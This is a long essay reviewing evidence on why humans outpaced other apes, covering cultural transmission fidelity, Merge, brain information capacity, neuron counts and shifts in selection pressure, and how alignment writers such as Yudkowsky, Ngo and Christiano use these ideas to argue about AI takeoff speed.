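Even a rise in accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent halves the rate of failure and so roughly doubles how long a skill lasts. At 90 per cent accuracy, a skill gains less than one improvement on average before it disappears, compared with nearly ten at 99 per cent. Each improvement gives later learners a better starting point.

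Few learners are that accurate. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, judge that even 90 per cent accuracy is rare in humans. Birdsong is one of the most accurately copied traditions in other animals, yet it has an error rate of 15 to 25 per cent per generation, even though young birds learn from several tutors and make many attempts. So a skill that each learner picks up from one randomly chosen person will eventually vanish unless something makes up for the losses.

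Learning from several people can make up for copying errors. Suppose a share *x* of the population has a skill, and each learner tries to pick it up from *n* people chosen at random. If *p* is the fidelity of copying, meaning the chance of learning the skill from someone who has it, the share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − *px*)^*n*. While the skill is rare, this is roughly *npx*, so the skill spreads only if *np* is greater than 1. With two teachers per learner, the skill dies out if fidelity is 50 per cent or lower. At 60 per cent fidelity, the share with the skill settles at about 56 per cent of the population, and at 70 per cent fidelity, at about 82 per cent. With ten teachers, a fidelity of only 23 per cent is enough for about 90 per cent of the population to have the skill.

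Small groups also lose skills by chance, but they show the same threshold. Enquist and colleagues calculated that a slight rise in fidelity can turn a skill that soon disappears into one that lasts almost indefinitely.

A species could therefore cross the threshold through a change in its social life alone. If young animals could watch several tolerant adults instead of mainly their mothers, *n* would rise even if *p* stayed the same. Human children have many people to learn from. In one study of the Maya that Enquist and colleagues cite, 64 per cent of sons learned to hunt from their fathers, 13 per cent from other relatives and 23 per cent from people outside the family.

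Animals can also make up for poor copying by rediscovering a skill. But if each learner has one teacher and copying is 90 per cent faithful, keeping a skill in 90 per cent of a population would require about 47 per cent of those who failed to learn it to discover it themselves, and a skill that easy to discover hardly needs culture to sustain it. If chimpanzees depend heavily on rediscovery, their traditions should consist of skills that one inventive chimpanzee could discover alone. Critics of the claim that chimpanzees have cumulative culture say this is the case.

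### Simulated cultures

These calculations concern the survival of one skill at a time. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated whole cultures. Each group started with two simple skills out of a possible ten. At each step, the group invented another of the ten, combined two skills it already had, modified one, or lost one. Lewis and Laland ran 5,000 steps for each group, tried many combinations of the probabilities of these four events, and measured the number, complexity and usefulness of the skills at the end. They used the rate of loss to represent transmission fidelity, since groups that copy badly lose more skills.

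On its own, loss explained 75 per cent of the variation in a combined measure of how cumulative the cultures were. Combination explained 30 per cent and modification 10 per cent, while invention from scratch had no significant effect. Culture built up only when losses made up no more than half of all events, and it became much richer when that share fell from 50 to 40 per cent.

This threshold is partly a result of arithmetic. The four probabilities added up to 1, so when the loss rate was above one half, a group lost skills more often than it gained them, and its culture could not grow for long. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the four rates varied independently. Loss was again the most important, but modification now mattered more than combination.

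The kind of creativity also mattered. Two sets of simulated groups had the same loss rate, 40 per cent. The number of skills levelled off at a few dozen in the set that relied heavily on fresh invention, but grew exponentially into the hundreds in the set that did more combining and modifying. Lewis and Laland therefore give little credit to the lone genius, but their simulated groups could always combine and modify what they knew. A believer in a core could argue that this ability is what needs explaining. The simulations show how better copying affects creatures that can already recombine ideas, but not how well apes can recombine them. Lewis and Laland also could not place real species on their scale, because nobody had measured typical fidelity in different species.

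### The collective brain

Henrich and his collaborators call a population whose members learn from one another a *collective brain*. A larger population produces more lucky accidents and more ideas to combine, and better-connected people encounter more of each other's ideas. Henrich cites evidence that larger and denser populations tend to produce more patents, and that larger groups of learners in experiments arrive at more sophisticated products. He also cites evidence that successful innovators often have contacts in several intellectual communities but do not have the highest IQs. Finally, he points to cases in which different people made the same discovery at about the same time, as often happens and as happened with calculus, the telephone and natural selection, presumably because the ideas they built on were already in circulation.

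More connection isn't always better. Laboratory studies in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* found that partly connected groups also do well. Henrich accepts that a population can be too tightly connected, though he thinks few ever were. One likely reason is that when everyone copies the same early success, people stop exploring alternatives and then have less to combine.

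The patent figures may partly reflect inventive people moving to cities. The experiments avoid that problem, and they show that groups of people achieve more when they are larger or share more, which Yudkowsky doesn't deny. But because all the volunteers are human, the experiments can't show how far a large, well-connected population of chimpanzees would get.

### How a small change could be enough

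Together, these arguments explain how a minor biological difference could have had enormous results. Apes that copied each other slightly better, or tolerated larger groups, could cross the threshold at which skills last long enough to be improved. Their descendants would then accumulate tools and techniques that no individual could have invented, even though each brain still worked much as before, with no new general mechanism required. This account shares Yudkowsky's premises that the biological change was small and the gain very large, but it locates most of the gain in shared culture rather than in the individual.

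Culture would soon have changed the brain as well. Once there was plenty worth learning, natural selection favoured the people who learned it best, and they added to what others could learn. Biologists call this feedback gene–culture coevolution. Cooking, for example, probably led to our small teeth and short colons. Henrich attributes the growth of the brain over the last two million years to the same process, because people needed larger brains to store what they learned from their elders. If he is right, brains could have grown without the better algorithms that Yudkowsky infers.

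Cumulative culture is hard to start because a large brain built for learning from others uses a lot of energy and brings little benefit while the others know little worth learning. Following Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, Henrich describes this as a valley in fitness, meaning that animals on the way to cumulative culture would do worse before they did better. He suspects that a change in climate and habitat carried our ancestors across, without any special mutation beforehand.

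Cumulative culture is hard to reach in evolutionary models. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations in which social learning was already widespread developed it under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85 per cent accurate, but populations that began by learning alone needed nearly 100 per cent accuracy. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) finds that accurate copying evolves when learning alone is infrequent and carries a fitness penalty, and more reliably when the things to learn are simple. These restrictive conditions could explain why many animals learn from each other but few, if any, build on what they learn.

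This gives the cultural side an answer to Yudkowsky's question of why chimpanzees never caught up. They could have been close to the threshold in ability and still gained nothing from a small step towards it. But a valley that is hard for chimpanzees to cross was also hard for our ancestors. In the simulations, solitary learners can cross it only if they copy almost perfectly, which would make our ancestors' success seem extremely unlikely. That requirement is probably too strict. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* acknowledges that its assumptions are biased against social learning, and our ancestors didn't start as solitary learners, since all apes learn from each other to some extent.

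Abstract thought is harder to attribute to culture because it seems to belong to individuals. Henrich replies that much of it depends on culturally inherited tools. Many societies probably counted "one, two, three, many", and people without a number system have difficulty telling 35 cherries from 36. Children who train on an abacus can later calculate very quickly by imagining one.

He also reports a suggestion by his colleague Zeng and others that culture could have made more layers of abstraction worth having. A learner who knows that birds have hollow bones can infer that an unfamiliar sparrow has them too. Such layered categories become more useful as a learner gets more examples, and culture lets people get examples from others' experience with little effort. On this account, the human brain did become better at general reasoning, as Yudkowsky believes, but culture caused the improvement.

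Yudkowsky and Henrich also disagree about why humans became good at understanding other minds. Yudkowsky suggested, only as a possible story, that our ancestors modelled each other to outwit rivals. Henrich thinks they did it to learn. He cites experiments in which children could use their insight into another person either to learn or to manipulate, and chose to learn even when this left them worse off. These experiments are evidence about how the ability develops in childhood, but it may have first evolved for a different reason.

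### What language adds

An animal that learns only by imitation has to be present when somebody demonstrates the skill. It sees the movements but not the reason for them, and it can't learn from events that nobody repeats. Language removes these limits. Someone who survives eating a poisonous toad can warn a whole village, so nobody else has to eat one. A teacher can raise *p* by saying which part of a demonstration matters and correcting a pupil's mistake, and can raise *n* by speaking to many learners at once. Words also let people combine ideas before trying them out. Experiments with human volunteers support at least the claim about fidelity, since the reviewed studies found improvements more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk.

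Tomasello thinks the essential step came before words. In one study, an experimenter kept putting blocks on a plate for a child building a tower. When the blocks ran out, the child pointed at the empty plate to ask for more, expecting the adult to understand. Chimpanzees in a similar situation with food didn't point. In his account, people who already shared goals began to gesture and mime to refer to things out of sight, and speech developed from this. Bones and artefacts are too scarce to confirm this account, so his evidence comes from living children and apes.

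Languages are also products of cultural evolution that accumulates over generations. According to Henrich, the languages of larger populations have more words, more speech sounds and a wider range of grammatical tools. Human biology has adapted as well. Compared with other primates, humans have a throat that can produce more sounds, finer nervous control of the tongue and hands, and an unusual ability to mimic sounds. These traits make it easier to produce and copy signals, but none of them is a general reasoning mechanism.

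### Merge

A compact core could still explain grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argue that one new mental operation, which they call *Merge*, made human language possible. Merge joins two items into a single unit, which it can then join to something else. It can join "the" and "toad" into "the toad", then "ate" and "the toad" into "ate the toad", and eventually build sentences that contain other sentences. This one operation lets a speaker build an unlimited number of structures from a limited vocabulary.

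Chomsky and Berwick think that a small genetic change produced Merge in one step. They reason that an operation either can apply to its own results or can't, so there was no partial version for selection to improve. They also think Merge served thought before speech, by letting individuals combine concepts in new ways. If so, cumulative culture came later and built up because individuals already had an unlimited supply of thoughts to pass on. Merge would then be what Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for, a short principle that appeared late and works on any subject for which the mind has concepts.

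Tomasello and Henrich both doubt that natural selection wired grammar into the brain. Tomasello watched his daughter learn her first verbs by trial and error, and concluded that language is too complicated to have "evolved like the opposable thumb". That objection is stronger against a detailed innate grammar than against Merge, whose appeal is its simplicity. Henrich accepts that innate features of the mind shape languages, but questions whether any evolved specifically for language. He has seen no persuasive proposal for one that did, given how widely languages differ. Merge could survive Henrich's objection too, since its defenders think it arose for thought.

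The claim that Merge arrived all at once is more vulnerable. Merge is defined as a single operation with no halfway stage, but a brain's ability to carry it out can improve gradually. An animal with little working memory might manage two levels of structure and its descendants three, and each extra level could be useful. Even if Chomsky and Berwick are right, Merge would provide only part of the core that Yudkowsky describes. Merge could build the structure of any possible plan, but Yudkowsky's core also has to search among those plans for one that works.

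### How alignment researchers use the view

In his written statement of September 2021, Ngo used the cultural account to explain the gap without a major change in the brain's algorithms. He named three differences between humans and chimpanzees: humans have bigger brains, they grow up in a rich culture, and they have many small adaptations of motivation and attention, such as infants' interest in speech and mimicry, that make them much better at learning from others. Ngo thought that chimpanzees already have a fair amount of general intelligence but did not evolve to apply it to the skills that make humans powerful. Because cultural accumulation is so sensitive to how faithfully knowledge is passed on, there was little culture to make such skills worth having.

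Ngo predicted from this that chimpanzees with human motivation and attention, raised in a human culture, could do many manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. He also predicted that a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence would be better at science than humans if it were as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to moving about a forest. He admitted that this second case was strange. It also shows how much the disagreement depends on definitions, since Yudkowsky would presumably say that a species that made discoveries in new sciences had the core, whatever Ngo called it.

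Ngo concluded that AI systems trained on human language have a culture to learn from at the start, so later systems cannot make a large gain by acquiring one. Other alignment writers have since made the same argument from the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans differ from other apes mainly in their skills for learning from others, and that their wider abilities grow from these skills. Its main support comes from tests in which toddlers did better than chimpanzees on social tasks but not on physical ones. Chimpanzees could not benefit from better cultural learning without a culture to learn from, which could not form until they became better at learning. This problem did not arise for language models because their training data already contained human culture.

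In this argument, humans gained the ability to accumulate knowledge by crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once. In his 2013 paper Yudkowsky accepts that humans may have crossed such a threshold, but asks how far past it we are. People pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly, whereas AI systems could copy complete skills to each other, so humans might be only 1 per cent of the way across. He also gives the other side's answer, which supposes that a civilisation's achievements depend on the total amount of thinking its members share. Going from sharing nothing to sharing 1 per cent could then matter more than everything after it, and a hundred million people who share 1 per cent would still outdo a thousand who share everything. Against that, he notes that the printing press seems to have brought greater returns than writing or speech had, although it only made an existing kind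 of sharing cheaper.

Carl Shulman, commenting on Ngo's statement, suggested that similar thresholds might exist inside a single mind. A long piece of reasoning fails if any step goes wrong, and the arithmetic is the same as for a skill passed from person to person. A reasoner who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time averages nine correct steps before an error, while one who is right 99 per cent of the time averages 99. So even if AI systems can't repeat the gain that culture brought, small improvements in reliability might still make them much more capable.

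### Linear algebra and joint causes

The best-known reply to the cultural account is Yudkowsky's thought experiment about chimpanzees that can copy skills directly from brain to brain but still never learn linear algebra. He has an imagined reader present it and conclude that communication and individual intelligence have "a joint causal dependency". Science requires both writing and minds able to do science, so it makes little sense to ask which one produced it.

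The fidelity model supports this reply more than its users usually notice. It treats *p* as a measure of copying, which is reasonable for a skill like fishing for ants, because a learner can reproduce the movements without knowing why they work. But a pupil who copies the symbols of linear algebra perfectly and can't solve a new problem hasn't learned it. For subjects like this, *p* depends on how well the learner understands, and a chimpanzee's *p* may be close to zero however many teachers it has. A theory that explains human success by high fidelity therefore still has to explain how humans can understand these subjects.

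*The elephant in the room* makes a related argument about technology. It accepts that learning from others spreads technical knowledge far better than learning alone, but argues that humans may be able to acquire and develop that knowledge because of a way of thinking that isn't social.

The cultural side has a good answer to Yudkowsky's version of the thought experiment, which is that a million years is long enough for genes to change. If chimpanzees began to share skills perfectly, those best able to use and improve the growing stock of skills would have more surviving young, and the species' brains would have changed by the end. The experiment gives the opposite result only if we assume their biology stays fixed, and Henrich's theory is that culture changes biology.

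General reasoning and cumulative culture seem to have appeared in the same species at about the same time, which would be an odd coincidence if they were unrelated. If each made the other more valuable, we would expect them to have grown together.

Proponents of the cultural explanation can't plausibly claim that individual brains hardly matter today. Children from any human society can learn mathematics at school, and no chimpanzee has come close, so the two must differ greatly in what they can learn. But individual ability can be a cause alongside culture without having a small core. Better working memory, longer childhoods, closer attention to teachers and more patience with difficult problems would each make a pupil more likely to master linear algebra, and selection could have produced them one at a time.

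## The case for a larger brain of the same kind

Better memory, closer attention and faster learning may all have the same cause. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that individual humans outperform other primates in nearly every domain because human brains handle more information, and that evolution added no new mechanism. If so, Yudkowsky is right that individual brains became much more capable, but wrong about the change that caused this.

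Cantlon and Piantadosi define *information capacity* as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as perception, memory and reasoning. An ape that understood tools better would gain little if it couldn't remember what it had learned or use it in a plan. They therefore suspect that no single faculty could have improved very far unless capacity rose throughout the brain.

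They think the increase is genetic, but they don't offer it as an alternative to cultural explanations. In their account, an increasingly demanding culture created pressure for more capacity, and people later invented writing to store information outside their heads. They want to explain what changed in the individual mind, which they think cultural theories leave vague.

### Why not one special ability

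Psychologists have proposed many single abilities as the key to human thought, including grammar, imitation, detecting cheats, reasoning about relations, and *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know and want. Cantlon and Piantadosi call these "silver bullets". The proposals can't all be right, since each makes a different ability decisive, and each explains too little. For example, an instinct for grammar doesn't explain mathematics or toolmaking. A theory that combined the proposals into a patchwork of adaptations would predict nothing, because it would assign every human skill its own adaptation after the fact.

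Yudkowsky could agree with all of this, because the core he proposes is general. He and Cantlon and Piantadosi disagree about whether anything new appeared in the human lineage. Cantlon and Piantadosi review evidence that other animals have at least a little of every supposedly unique human ability. Chimpanzees who have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, and crows can do simple versions of the task.

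In one study, people from the United States and the Amazon learned sequences of symbols and tended to treat them as nested, with one pair inside another. Macaques needed extra training before they did the same, and children with better working memory did it more. This fits poorly with Chomsky and Berwick's view that a brain either has Merge or lacks it. Nesting also soon becomes too hard for people. Hardly anyone can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of embedding.

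Low capacity may also explain why apes learn so little from one another. An animal that learns by watching can't set the pace, so it has to take in the whole demonstration as it happens. In a puzzle-box experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned solutions of one or two stages from others, but only children learned the three-stage solutions. In the fidelity model, more capacity would raise *p*, especially for long and complicated skills. Greater capacity could therefore be the small biological change that the cultural account requires.

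### Memory and learning speed

If the difference between humans and chimpanzees is capacity, humans should do better even at tasks that don't involve language or other minds. In one such task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds needed 96.

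Memory tests show similar gaps between people and monkeys. People took 30 trials to learn to tell sequences apart with 90 per cent accuracy, and macaques took 400. In another test, monkeys' memories faded about three times as fast as humans'. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000.

A special ability for grammar or mind-reading would not predict these results, so they are good evidence of a broad difference, but weaker evidence that the difference is innate. A three-year-old has already spent years with toys, words and adults who set puzzles, and Cantlon and Piantadosi credit instruction with part of children's advantage. Practice also narrows some gaps. After a year of training, chimpanzees who saw five numerals flash on a screen could touch the numerals' positions in order about as accurately as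 people. With six numerals, the chimpanzees scored 65 per cent and people scored 80 per cent.

### How more of the same could produce something new

An explanation based on greater capacity has to account for why humans do algebra and chimpanzees do none. Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that learners can't detect some patterns unless they can hold enough of the pattern in memory at once. Someone who can remember only three items of the sequence ABAB sees AB or ABA, and neither is long enough to show that the pair AB repeats.

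They demonstrate this with a computer model that looks for the shortest program able to produce a given sequence. For "abbabbabb", the instruction to repeat "abb" three times is shorter than the sequence, so the model has found a rule it can extend to longer sequences. No program is shorter than a very short sequence, so even an ideal learner can only memorise it. Finding rules became useful only when the model could hold more than four or five items in memory. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also involves four items. A modest gain in memory around this point could separate animals that memorise from animals that find rules.

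Apes and monkeys, however, are already close to the threshold. Baboons can reproduce sequences of three or four positions, and the chimpanzees in the numeral task managed five. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that comparing relations takes up more capacity than remembering positions. But they acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure, because it varies with the material and people compress what they remember into chunks. Without an independent measure, one can attribute almost any failure by an ape to a lack of capacity.

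Children's development loosely fits the idea. The paper cites research in which children handle relations with one term at age one, two terms at two, three at five and four at eleven. Elsewhere it says children first grasp four-item rules between three and five, which is hard to reconcile with that timetable. It also reports that, between three and five, children's ability to handle relations accounts for 80 per cent of the age-related variation in their understanding of other people's false beliefs. But nearly all abilities improve between those ages, so these two could improve together without one causing the other.

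A better case comes from a child and a bonobo who both learned to use a symbol keyboard. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood far more than he produced, and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from the reverse. But he had trouble with requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which is grammatically simple but mentions two things to fetch. This looks like a limit on how much he could hold in mind.

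Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to theorems about computers. A computer whose memory grows more slowly than log(log(*n*)), where *n* is the length of its input, can recognise only patterns that need a fixed amount of memory. It can't check whether a row of a's is followed by an equally long row of b's, because that requires counting. But these theorems are about how memory grows as inputs become longer without limit. Chimpanzees and humans both have finite memories, so the theorems strictly put them in the same class, and doubling a finite memory doesn't change that. The model with short sequences is more relevant, and perhaps so is the history of machine learning, in which larger general-purpose systems overtook ones that experts had tailored to speech, vision or chess.

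### Counting neurons

Cantlon and Piantadosi look to the neurons of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, for the physical basis of capacity. The textbook figure for the whole human brain used to be 100 billion neurons, but Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that none of the senior neuroscientists she consulted could cite a source for it.

Herculano-Houzel described how her laboratory counts neurons to Muehlhauser (2014) in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, an interview that MIRI published. Researchers break up preserved brain tissue in detergent, which leaves the cell nuclei floating freely. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so they can dye the nuclei, count those in a few small samples under a microscope, and scale the count up to the full volume. A second stain that marks neurons shows what share of the cells are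 neurons. Counting the cells in a human brain takes about a month.

The counts showed that brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. When a rodent brain gains neurons, the neurons also get larger, so ten times as many neurons make the brain about 35 times heavier. In primates the neurons stay roughly the same size, so ten times as many make the brain only about 11 times heavier. Herculano-Houzel used these two rules to predict how many neurons a rodent brain and a primate brain would have if each weighed as much as a human brain.

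| | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (estimated from counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The human brain has about the number of neurons expected for a primate brain of its size. The match is closer for the whole brain than for the cortex, which has fewer neurons than predicted. This is a small problem for Cantlon and Piantadosi, who attribute human capacity partly to a denser cortex. By these figures, the human cortex is larger than an ape's but not unusually dense.

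The human neuron count is also less certain than its wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the figure of 86 billion, and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. But even 99 billion is only slightly above the prediction for a primate, so the main conclusion still holds.

The evidence for other apes is thinner. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, but these are predictions from the primate rule. Her laboratory had checked the rule against the cerebellums of orangutans and one gorilla. If the predictions are right, humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which is close to the ratio of their brain volumes.

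### Does size explain little?

These numbers bear on Yudkowsky's claim that size explains little. They count against his argument that if a scaled-up ape brain had been enough, it would have evolved much sooner. Herculano-Houzel's explanation for the delay is that neurons use a lot of energy. Each billion uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so the human brain uses about 516. Adding 60 billion neurons to an ape-sized brain would take another 360 kilocalories a day, which great apes probably can't get from a raw diet in the hours they have for feeding. She thinks brains grew when our ancestors learned to cook, which let them eat more energy in less time.

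Cooking could also explain the brain growth that Yudkowsky takes as evidence of better algorithms. It would have made it easier to get enough energy for extra neurons, even if they were no more useful than before.

However, the counts can't show that the algorithms stayed the same. Turning a brain into soup destroys its connections, and a change in how the brain processes information would presumably be in those connections. Two brains with the same counts could therefore work quite differently. Herculano-Houzel herself accepts that changes in the relative size of particular areas may matter.

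Researchers have most suspected the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and self-control. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats old measurements in which this area makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human cortex and 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. Newer counts by Gabi and colleagues, described in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016), show no relative expansion in the number of prefrontal neurons. Muehlhauser also asked Herculano-Houzel about work by Smaers and Soligo, who found that most of the variation in primate brain structure doesn't follow brain size. She replied that parts of a brain can grow at different rates while each keeps the normal primate relation between its size and its number of neurons. Smaers and Soligo's finding also supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because great apes share with humans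 the distinctive investment in prefrontal wiring that they report.

Yudkowsky's best evidence comes from Herculano-Houzel's own comparison of species. Gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans have about three times as many as gorillas, but only the second step led to mathematics. She suggests that the benefits of extra neurons may grow exponentially, because neurons work in combination, and that there may be thresholds. That is possible, but it explains a surprising result after the fact. Cantlon and Piantadosi's four-item threshold is the most specific version of this explanation so far. A change in algorithm at the same stage would produce the same observable difference.

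### General ability in other primates

If an old mechanism simply grew, primates with larger brains should be better at many kinds of problem. In one test, an animal chooses between two objects, one of which hides food. Once it has learned which to choose, the experimenter replaces them with a new pair. An animal that understands the task learns each new pair faster. Deaner and colleagues pooled many such experiments in 2006 and found that apes improved faster than Old World monkeys, which did better than prosimians, the group that includes lemurs. Some primates learn a general rule when the experimenter switches the reward to the other object, while prosimians tend to learn each switch as a new problem.

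In 2007 Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted the cognitive abilities of non-human primates better than the other measures they compared, including brain size relative to the body. For example, capuchin monkeys have much larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, but gorillas outperform them. This fits a theory in which ability depends on the total number of neurons.

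It is less clear that a single ability explains the rankings. In their 2017 review, *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik concluded that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, because animals that do well on one task tend to do well on others. They warned that this correlation needs further tests before anyone treats it as a real general ability. In a published reply, the cognitive scientist Franck Ramus argued that general intelligence could emerge from several abilities that each evolved because it was useful in its own right. The same doubt applies to comparisons between species. Apes might outdo lemurs because they have one better mechanism, or because many separate mechanisms improved as their brains grew.

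### A core older than humans

If general ability rises with brain size from lemurs to apes, whatever makes a primate's mind general is far older than the human line. It could still be simple, because a brain that grows by adding more of the same tissue needs few new genetic instructions. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation may have been enough to enlarge the human brain by prolonging its growth before birth.

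This account is compatible with a compact core, but the chimpanzee comparison would then show how much an existing mechanism gained from more neurons, and would no longer suggest that the mechanism first evolved in hominids. Capacity could also help explain why humans fit Yudkowsky's description of the core so much more closely than other animals do. A mind that searches through imagined plans has to hold several possible actions and their results at once, so the same search would reach further with more capacity.

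The theory can't tell us that the old mechanism was compact, though, since extra neurons could equally well improve hundreds of specialised parts.

### Larger brains, and smaller ones

Elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, so they should be more intelligent if size were enough. Herculano-Houzel predicted that an elephant's brain, which is about three times as heavy as a human's, would have fewer neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that it has 257 billion, three times as many as a human's, but that 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps to control the trunk. The elephant's cortex is twice the size of ours but has only a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex is what limits intelligence. She revised her theory after her prediction failed, although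 Roth and Dicke had already favoured cortical neurons in 2005.

Whales are a harder case because the counts conflict. Researchers who counted cells in thin slices of cortex and scaled up estimated 13 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, 15 billion in the harbour porpoise and over 37 billion in the pilot whale, more than twice the human average. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the soup method and found only 3.2 billion in the minke. They studied half of one animal's brain, and the group includes Herculano-Houzel, who has a theory at stake. But their count of the other cells in the cortex agrees fairly well with the earlier study's, so a general failure of the method is unlikely. They think the earlier researchers sampled too little of the cortex. Using the soup method on a pilot whale would be a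 stronger test, since their rules predict about 3 billion neurons for that species too.

The human advantage is also smaller when only cortical neurons are counted. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues estimate that the human cortex has only twice as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, so on the larger-brain account, a twofold difference has to explain most of the gap in ability.

Neanderthals raise the opposite difficulty, because their brains were as large as ours. Herculano-Houzel estimates that Neanderthals and the earlier *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion neurons, which is within the modern range. These estimates are calculated from skull volumes, so they add no evidence beyond brain size. If capacity depends on the number of neurons, Neanderthals should have been about as able as modern humans, and any large difference in achievement between the two species must have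 come from culture, population or wiring.

Differences among living people are the hardest for the theory to explain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies of the human cortex, which found 10 to 25 billion, 14.7 to 32 billion and 7.2 to 14.4 billion neurons. The lowest count, 7.2 billion, is below the roughly 8 billion that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues' comparison implies for a gorilla. Differences in method may explain part of that, but within each study the highest count was at least double the lowest. Presumably nearly all of these people could talk and do arithmetic.

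Cantlon and Piantadosi say that their theory concerns differences between species, not within them. Herculano-Houzel gives a similar warning, and reports preliminary evidence that rats with larger brains don't have more neurons than other rats of the same age. Evolution can still link brain size to neuron number within a species. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) compared guppies bred for large or small brains and found that the larger brains had correspondingly more neurons.

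That supports the connection between brain size and number of neurons, but not the one between number of neurons and ability. If one person can have twice as many cortical neurons as another and both can learn algebra, it is hard to see why a similar difference should separate people from gorillas in ability, unless the two people share something else that gorillas lack. Yudkowsky would say they share better algorithms, and Henrich would say they share a culture and the ability to learn from it.

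## The case that evolution was selecting for other things

Better algorithms, cumulative culture and extra neurons are possible explanations of what our ancestors gained. Christiano's argument is about why they gained it so fast, and it is compatible with any of the three. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defends a forecast that AI will transform the world gradually, with world output doubling over four years before it ever doubles in one. The rise of humans looks like a counterexample, because apes had little effect on the planet for millions of years and then a slightly modified ape took it over.

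### A change in what selection rewarded

Christiano answers that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection never favored skill at it, which Ngo named the *changing selection pressures argument*. The abilities that help a chimpanzee survive and breed overlap only partly with the ones that make humans powerful. When selection isn't acting on an ability, easy improvements to it can go unused for millions of years. If conditions then change so that toolmaking or learning from others leads to more offspring, those improvements spread one after another, and the ability rises quickly.

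The Price equation, a standard result that Yudkowsky cites in his 2013 paper, shows how abrupt the switch can be. In its simplest form, the average of an inherited trait changes from one generation to the next by

Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W*

where *z* is an animal's score on the trait, *w* is its number of offspring and *W* is the average number of offspring. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half the animals in a population score 110 on some ability and half score 90. If both halves average two offspring, the covariance is zero and the ability stays where it is. If the abler half averages 2.2 offspring and the other half 1.8, and the young take after their parents exactly, the average rises by one point per generation. It would gain fifty points in fifty generations if the supply of useful variation held out. The rise can begin without any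 new mechanism in the animals, because all that has to change is the link between the ability and the number of offspring.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it adds one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, though the products are no better. Ngo mentions two biological parallels, invasive species and traits such as showy plumage that quickly become exaggerated once mates begin to prefer them. He thinks the sudden change in both cases reflects a new objective more than a species quickly getting fitter in the same environment.

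A jump on a measure that evolution had not been selecting for is therefore poor evidence of a new core. The jump may have been fast only because many easy improvements were still available. A sudden rise in an ability that selection had been improving all along, such as finding food, would be much harder to explain this way. The argument also implies that humans and chimpanzees should differ less at tasks that both lineages always needed to do well.

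Christiano gives two reasons why selection would neglect abilities that turned out to be so useful. Selection has no foresight, so it can't favour a skill for its value to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, however much the group gains.

None of this implies that the biological change was larger or more complicated. The simple changes that Christiano allows for might be a stronger urge to watch one's elders or the compact mechanism that Yudkowsky has in mind. If the argument is right, we can't infer what the change was from how fast it happened.

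### How much the jump should count

Christiano adds that the prior probability of his story limits how much anyone can learn from the jump. One way to spell this out is to suppose that intelligence is an ordinary technology, which normally improves in small steps, and let *p* be the probability that evolution would still produce a jump through a change in what it selected for. The rival theory, that intelligence is special, can give the jump a probability of at most 1. Seeing the jump can therefore multiply the odds in favour of the rival theory by at most 1/*p*, which is a factor of two if *p* is one half and ten if *p* is one tenth.

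Yudkowsky replied, in a written exchange with Christiano in September 2021, that theories which explain away the few contrary facts often don't deserve a high prior. That is a fair general warning, but he had already accepted part of this theory in 2013, when he granted that selection had almost certainly come to focus on brains.

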